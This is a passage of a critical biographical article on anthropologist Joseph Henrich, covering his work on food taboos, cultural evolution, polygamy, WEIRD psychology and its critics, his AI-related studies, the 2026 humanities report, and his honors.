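Some of the fish are dangerous. Ciguatera, the most common kind of fish poisoning, comes from a microscopic organism that lives on seaweed. The poison builds up along the food chain and is usually worst in large predatory fish. It can harm a fetus and pass to a baby in breast milk. Of 60 adults chosen at random, 58 percent remembered at least one case of seafood poisoning, with acute symptoms that lasted about a week.

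In *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (2010), Joseph and Natalie Henrich investigated whether local food taboos protect women and their babies. Their team asked mothers in three villages about 17 foods. More than 87 percent of the women said that moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle were forbidden during pregnancy. These were the foods the researchers had included because they can be toxic. Fewer than 5 percent named yams, cassava or fruit. While breastfeeding, most women still avoided the most toxic fish but went back to eating turtle.

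The researchers then took detailed histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and calculated how often the women had suffered fish poisoning at different times.

| Period of a woman's adult life | Chance of fish poisoning, per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% |
| Pregnant | 4.3% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% |

The risk was therefore about 60 percent lower during breastfeeding. For pregnancy, Henrich and Henrich report a 30 percent reduction, which matches the figure for the last 28 weeks. Over the whole pregnancy the reduction is nearly 40 percent, but including the early months may exaggerate the effect of the taboos, because many women feel sick then and avoid all fish.

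Almost every woman kept the main taboos, so the researchers could not compare those who did with those who didn't. They acknowledge that something else might explain the lower rates. The figures also depend on women's memories of illnesses that could have happened many years earlier. However, women reported craving fish while breastfeeding, when they were poisoned least, which supports the researchers' case.

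The researchers also tested the theory Henrich had brought from UCLA by asking 44 women how they had learned the taboos. Most named a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law. Nearly a third mentioned village elders, and almost a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5 percent mentioned their own experience. Henrich and Henrich argue that learning from both family and respected experts keeps the taboos accurate. Learning from one's mother is easy, but small mistakes would pile up over generations if some women did not also check with a woman known for her expertise.

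Not every taboo was useful. Some women avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless, and the researchers suspected that these women were extending the rule about morays to a similar-looking animal. Pregnancy taboos elsewhere usually don't concern poison. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns* (2025) cites a review by Maggiulli and colleagues, who found that most pregnancy taboos in farming societies restrict carbohydrates, because people fear a difficult birth. The Yasawa taboos are good evidence that a custom can protect people from a danger, but they don't show how common such protection is.

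### The Secret of Our Success

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the first of his two books for general readers, Henrich argued that such customs explain how humans became so different from other animals. He restated the argument more briefly in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023).

He begins with explorers who got lost. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 Americans into the forests of Darien, in Panama, against the advice of the local Cuna people. They were experienced outdoorsmen, but once their fishhook broke they could not catch fish, and they failed to make usable spears or canoes. They ate poisonous plants and animals, including a toad. Palm nuts kept most of them alive but dissolved their teeth. Six men died before a British survey team, with Cuna guides and canoes, rescued the rest. The Cuna had lived well in the same forest for centuries at least. Henrich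 concludes that people survive much more because of what they learn from others than because they are clever.

Strain's party shows how much newcomers need local knowledge, but it is weaker evidence of what people could discover for themselves with more time, and any story about lost explorers is likely to be about failure. Henrich's next example is stronger because it concerns people who are doing well. Many traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to corn meal. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin that the body cannot otherwise get from the corn, and so prevents pellagra, a serious disease. When researchers asked the cooks why they added it, they said it was just their custom and wasn't necessary. A cook who copies her elders faithfully stays healthy without knowing why. If she trusted her own judgment instead, she might well leave out the ash, because dinner would seem fine without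 it.

If useful knowledge builds up in this way, natural selection should favor people who are good at acquiring it. Henrich believes that this process began well over a million years ago and drove the growth of the human brain. Learners also had to work out whom to copy, so they came to look for signs of skill and success and to notice whom others were watching. In his view, this is the origin of prestige. People defer to experts in return for the chance to learn, but to bullies out of fear. Culture also changed human bodies. For example, once people cooked their food, they could manage with smaller stomachs and weaker jaws. Henrich calls this two-way process culture-gene coevolution.

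A rival theory is that humans evolved the ability to infer one another's thoughts mainly to outwit each other. Henrich points to experiments in which children could use this ability either to learn from a partner or to manipulate one, and used it to learn even when they had to give something up to do so. This supports his view, but experiments on modern children are only indirect evidence about what drove evolution a million years ago.

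The last part of the argument concerns what Henrich calls "collective brains". He holds that larger and better-connected populations improve their technology faster and can maintain more complicated tools. Suppose a skill is so difficult that only one learner in a hundred ever equals the local expert. In an isolated group of 30 learners, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one will do so, and otherwise the next generation has a worse teacher. Among 300 learners the chance is 95 percent. Ten isolated groups of 30 contain just as many people, and one of them will probably produce a new expert, but the other nine can't learn from that person. (These numbers are an illustration and not Henrich's own.)

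Henrich had applied this idea to Tasmania in 2004. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off from mainland Australia thousands of years earlier, and he argued that their toolkit became simpler because too few people remained in contact to keep difficult skills alive. Critics have answered that simpler tools may have suited the island well enough, and that population size is a poor guide to how complicated a people's tools are. Henrich's theory, though, depends on how many people learn from one another, which can be very different from the size of the population. The difficulty of the skill also matters a lot. If one learner in ten could equal the expert, even the isolated group of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of keeping the skill. To test the theory on a case like Tasmania, researchers would need to estimate how many people learned from one another thousands of years ago and what share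 of them could equal the expert.

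## Harvard, the book on Western psychology, and honors

Henrich joined Harvard's Department of Human Evolutionary Biology as a professor in 2015. Some accounts say he became its chair that year, but his 2019 curriculum vitae dates that post to 2018. He was director of graduate studies in 2016–17, and his department's page lists him in that role again in 2026. He is also the Ruth Moore Professor of Biological Anthropology, a title he did not list in 2019.

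His best-known work from these years is about marriage, which he had studied earlier for a court case in Canada.

### The polygamy case

Polygamy is a crime in Canada, but British Columbia had long avoided prosecuting anyone in the fundamentalist Mormon community of Bountiful, where some men had many wives. After a prosecution of two Bountiful leaders failed in 2009, the province asked its Supreme Court whether the ban was constitutional. The attorney general hired Henrich as a consultant and expert witness. Between 2010 and 2012 he wrote an affidavit on polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) around the world, reviewed other experts' affidavits, and testified under cross-examination.

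When rich men marry several wives, some other men cannot marry. For example, if a community has 100 men and 100 women, and the ten richest men marry three women each, 70 women are left for the other 90 men, so 20 men cannot marry. Henrich argued that these men have little to lose and will take more risks, including committing crimes. He also argued that competition for wives lowers the age at which girls marry, and that husbands spend money on getting another wife instead of on their children.

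Much of the evidence for this was indirect. The sociologists Robert Sampson, John Laub and Christopher Wimer had followed a group of American men from youth to old age and found that their odds of committing a crime were about 35 percent lower when they were married. In China, where families' preference for sons had left too few women, Lena Edlund and her colleagues found that crime rose by about 3 percent for each rise of 0.01 in the ratio of young men to young women. Neither study is about polygyny. They support the claim that unmarried men commit more crime, but they do not show that a few polygynous families in a country of 34 million would leave enough men unmarried to matter.

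The court also heard from Angela Campbell, a McGill University law professor who had interviewed women in Bountiful and reported that many of them did not think of themselves as coerced. In November 2011 Chief Justice Robert Bauman upheld the ban, except where it would criminalize minors who had married into polygamy.

Henrich, Boyd and Richerson turned the argument into an academic paper, *The Puzzle of Monogamous Marriage* (2012). About 85 percent of the societies that anthropologists have described allowed polygyny, and powerful men usually have the most to gain from it, so it is strange that monogamy spread through some of the richest and most unequal societies in history. They proposed that monogamy helps a society compete with its rivals because it reduces conflict among men and encourages fathers to invest in their children. The same year, Henrich won a five-year Canadian grant to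 study the evolution of kinship.

### The WEIRDest People in the World

The 2010 paper on WEIRD research subjects described how unusual Western people can be but didn't explain why. Henrich gave his explanation in *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), which McCants (2022) described in *Who Is He Calling WEIRD?* as a "big-think, global, social-science history".

The explanation starts with kin-based institutions, the norms that organize marriage, inheritance, residence and obligation around extended families or clans. Where these institutions are strong, people rely on relatives for land, protection, a spouse and care in old age, so they benefit from being loyal to their relatives, obeying elders and being wary of strangers. Henrich thinks most people in most complex societies lived this way, including the peoples of early medieval Europe.

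From late antiquity, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church began to forbid the practices that held such families together. It discouraged adoption and banned polygyny and marriage to in-laws, godparents and cousins. By the eleventh century, the ban on cousin marriage extended to sixth cousins, who share an ancestor seven generations back. Each person has up to 128 ancestors in that generation, so in a small village almost any neighbor might be too closely related to marry. In 1215 the Church relaxed the ban to cover only third cousins and closer relatives.

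Clans gradually lost their hold on their members, who could no longer marry within the clan or renew its alliances with the same neighboring families. Some family lines also died out, because a man without a son could no longer adopt one or take a second wife. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued in 1983 that the Church gained from this, since people without heirs often left it their land. Henrich's account doesn't depend on the Church having acted for gain. He thinks it had no idea what the long-term effects would be.

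People who could no longer rely on a clan had to find other sources of help. They joined monasteries, guilds, universities and chartered towns, all of which recruited unrelated members. To do well, people needed a good reputation among strangers and some skill or quality that set them apart. Over centuries, in Henrich's view, this made people more individualistic, less conformist and more willing to trust people they didn't know. They also came to judge others more by their intentions. Such people found it natural to trade in impersonal markets and to accept laws that gave rights to individuals instead of families. These markets and laws then strengthened the psychology that had helped produce them.

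### The 2019 test

Henrich had published the main statistical test of the theory a year before the book, with the economists Jonathan Schulz, Duman Bahrami-Rad and Jonathan Beauchamp. In *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (2019), they measured how many centuries the ancestors of each country's population had spent under the Western Church before 1500. They also used the Ethnographic Atlas, George Peter Murdock's database of traditional societies, to build an index of how strong kin-based institutions had been. The index combined cousin marriage, polygamy, extended families living together, clan organization and marriage within the community.

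They compared these measures with 24 psychological outcomes, drawn from surveys, experiments and everyday behavior. One outcome was unpaid parking tickets among United Nations diplomats in New York, who for years could ignore fines without penalty. Diplomats from Kuwait ran up nearly 250 tickets each per year, while those from Sweden and Canada had none. Other outcomes included voluntary blood donation and cooperation with strangers in economic games.

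Countries with longer exposure to the Western Church had weaker kin-based institutions. Their people were also more individualistic, less conformist, and fairer and more trusting toward strangers. But countries differ in many ways, so Schulz and his colleagues also compared regions within European countries, where people share a national government and usually a language, and found a similar pattern. They then looked at adults in Europe whose parents had immigrated. Among those who grew up in the same country, people whose parents came from places with longer Church exposure or weaker kin-based institutions tended to be more individualistic and trusting. This comparison is the most persuasive of the three because it largely removes the effects of the country's schools, laws and incomes. It can't remove the effects of everything else their parents brought with them, such as wealth or religion.

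### What could be wrong with it

The economist Morgan Kelly identified a general problem with such studies in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighboring places resemble each other in many ways, so almost any two things that vary smoothly across a map can seem related. Kelly took 27 published studies that linked modern outcomes to the distant past and replaced the historical explanation with randomly generated patterns. In most cases, the random pattern fitted the data better. The Western Church also spread through a connected part of the world that shared much else, including Roman rule and later the printing press. Comparing regions within one country reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because neighboring regions resemble each other too.

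Historians raise a different question, whether medieval people obeyed the rules. Years of exposure to the Church don't show how long the rules were enforced, and nobles could sometimes buy exemptions or cite a forgotten cousin relationship when they wanted to end a marriage. Constance Bouchard's 1981 article on noble marriages in the tenth and eleventh centuries gives Henrich's theory some support. She found that nobles generally avoided marrying close relatives and went to some trouble to find other spouses. King Henry I of France, for example, married a princess from Kiev. There is much less evidence about peasants, who made up most of the population and whose behavior matters most to the theory.

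The step in Henrich's argument from families to prosperity is the most open to criticism. Tracy Dennison and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2014), in *Does the European Marriage Pattern Explain Economic Growth?*, collected 4,705 observations from 39 European countries on how late women married, how many never married and how complex households were. They concluded that this family pattern did not cause Europe's economic success. Henrich could fairly answer that they compared parts of Europe where clans had mostly disappeared already, while his theory is about what happened when clans disappeared. But if nuclear families made markets and law possible across Europe, something else has to explain why England and the Netherlands grew rich so much earlier than other places with nuclear families.

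Any account of how the West became prosperous also has to include conquest and slavery. Henrich acknowledges these horrors but does not dwell on them because, he says, many other books do. That is reasonable in a book about psychology, but less so when he promises in the subtitle to explain how the West became "particularly prosperous".

Schulz has since tested another step in Henrich's argument. In *Kin Networks and Institutional Development* (2022), he found that medieval cities with longer exposure to the Church's marriage rules were more likely to become self-governing. This supports the order of events Henrich proposed, although Schulz is one of his collaborators and used a similar measure of exposure.

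### Research on artificial intelligence

Henrich has coauthored several projects on AI, usually to add cross-cultural comparison. Edmond Awad led *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), an online game about a driverless car with failed brakes that must kill one group or another. The team gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, while people in individualistic countries cared more about the number of lives saved.

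The game forced people to choose between the two groups. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat everyone equally, most did so for traits such as age and sex. The original answers therefore show what people choose when they have to discriminate, which is a poor basis for deciding how cars should behave.

*Machine Culture* (2023), led by Levin Brinkmann, applies the theory of cultural evolution to AI. Brinkmann, Henrich and their coauthors argued that machines now affect all the main processes of cultural evolution. Machines produce new ideas, as when Go programs invented moves that human players then copied, and they pass on knowledge through chatbots. Recommendation systems also influence which ideas people see and choose. The article sets out a theoretical framework, one part of which Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) later tested in an experiment. They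 found that writers who received ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another.

Mohammad Atari led the 2023 working paper *Which Humans?*, on whose psychology language models resemble. The researchers gave a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70). Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in later GPT models, whose answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country reduced the gap for 71 to 81 percent of countries. These models are all now well out of date.

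Henrich discussed AI more freely in a March 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. Patel suggested that AIs would have an enormous advantage in cultural learning because they could copy everything they knew and run in huge, connected populations. Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, but added that he did not have "strong opinions about any of this".

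He was more definite about what such a system might lack. He said many human innovations began as copying mistakes or chance meetings, and mentioned research showing that Silicon Valley companies cite each other's patents more when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and economic shocks also constantly bring new information into a society. He worried about a system that was too uniform and had too little of this noise. When Patel imagined copying a successful company of AIs a thousand times, Henrich replied that an exact copy might not work a decade later, though he thought keeping many different versions could solve the problem.

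Henrich was most interested in using AI to help groups of people solve problems, since people have things they care about and want to invent. He also pointed out that some of the most important human inventions were institutions that nobody designed. His example was the Church's transformation of the European family, which he wasn't sure an AI would have thought of.

### The report on anthropology

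In August 2025 the chancellors of Vanderbilt University and Washington University in St. Louis asked for an inquiry into whether scholarly standards in the humanities and related social sciences had declined. They were especially concerned about complaints that scholars misused natural science, held dubious ideas about truth, and let ideology distort their work. The philosopher Paul Boghossian assembled ten scholars, including Henrich, the only anthropologist. All ten signed a general report based on a separate internal study of each discipline. Vanderbilt released it on June 5, 2026, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Vanderbilt and WashU commissioned report on politicization of humanities fields sparks controversy* (2026).

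In his chapter on anthropology in the United States, Henrich writes that he accepted the job out of love for his field. Like many anthropologists, he thinks their work should ultimately improve people's lives, for example by fighting pandemics or digging wells. But he argues that researchers must first understand how the world works, which requires better theories and methods. He also thinks that earning tenure in other disciplines gives him an unusual perspective on anthropology.

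In *Report on the State of Scholarship in the Humanities*, Boghossian, Appiah and colleagues (2026) gave their harshest verdict to anthropology, which they named among "the most extreme cases". They described a widespread decline in standards, a rejection of objectivity, and a climate in which anthropologists punished reasonable dissent on political subjects. By contrast, the chapter on philosophy described that field as "generally healthy", according to Weinberg (2026) in *The Vanderbilt Report’s Sub-Report on Philosophy*.

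One of the commission's examples was a panel on biological sex that the American Anthropological Association accepted for its 2023 conference and then canceled, saying its premise contradicted "settled science". The association's president, Carolyn Rouse, defended the cancellation in an interview with the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. The interviewer, Stephanie Lee, cited a 2022 survey in which 42 percent of forensic anthropologists agreed that sex is binary and 56 percent disagreed. Rouse answered that she did not trust opinion research. Asked about Henrich, she said she had not heard of him before the report. These exchanges appear in *Anthropology bigwig defends her field against attacks that it’s moribund* (2026), a post hostile to Rouse on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

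That example supports the charge that the association suppressed dissent in at least one case, but it doesn't show how common this is. Boghossian and colleagues called their conclusions provisional, admitted that these mostly lacked the quantitative evidence a peer-reviewed study would need, and said their examples were not meant to establish how widespread the problems were. This admission is awkward for Henrich, who has spent his career asking anthropologists to measure things, and it is hard to reconcile with words like "widespread" and "routinely".

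Rouse made a similar objection in the association's formal response, calling the report a "sweeping verdict" based on selective evidence. Joy Connolly, president of the American Council of Learned Societies, regretted that the commission had not consulted the professional societies of the fields it criticized most, according to ACLS's *Joy Connolly Responds to State of Scholarship Report in Chronicle Letter* (2026). None of the criticized scholars one reporter reached had been told that the report cited them, according to an introduction to Hale (2026) in *A Response to the Report on Scholarship in the Humanities*.

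*Anthropology Defended* (2026), an issue of the association's magazine, Anthropology News, collected 13 responses. One was by Akhil Gupta, a former president of the association. The commission had quoted his 2021 address as an example of putting politics before knowledge.

The most balanced criticism came from Conrad Kottak, an anthropologist who had watched the field for sixty years. In *A Hit Job with Footnotes*, he agreed with Henrich that cultural anthropology had drifted away from science and deserved criticism for it. But he thought the commission had presented the worst statements from one part of one subfield as the whole discipline. Henrich's own career somewhat supports Kottak's point, since anthropology in the United States also includes archaeology and the biological anthropology in which he now holds a chair.

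The commission's most intrusive recommendation was that universities closely study individual departments, using experts with a range of views. WashU's provost has said the university has no current plans to take specific action.

### Honors

Henrich's curriculum vitae and Harvard University profile date his presidential early career award to 2004, while other accounts give 2003. The dates probably differ because the government presented the 2003 awards in 2004.

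| Year | Honor | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, United States | Research early in his career |
| 2009 | Early Career Award, Human Behavior and Evolution Society | Distinguished scientific contributions |
| 2010 | Killam Research Prize | Research at the University of British Columbia |
| 2013 | Margo Wilson Award, Human Behavior and Evolution Society | Best paper in *Evolution and Human Behavior*, on how children choose whom to learn from (with three coauthors) |
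| 2016 | Book of the Year, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | *The Secret of Our Success* |
| 2018 | Daniel M. Wegner Theoretical Innovation Prize, Society for Personality and Social Psychology | New theory in psychology |
| 2021 | Fellow of the Cognitive Science Society | Contributions to cognitive science |
| 2022 | Hayek Book Prize, Manhattan Institute | *The WEIRDest People in the World* |
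| 2026 | John J. Carty Award, National Academy of Sciences | Distinguished achievement in science |
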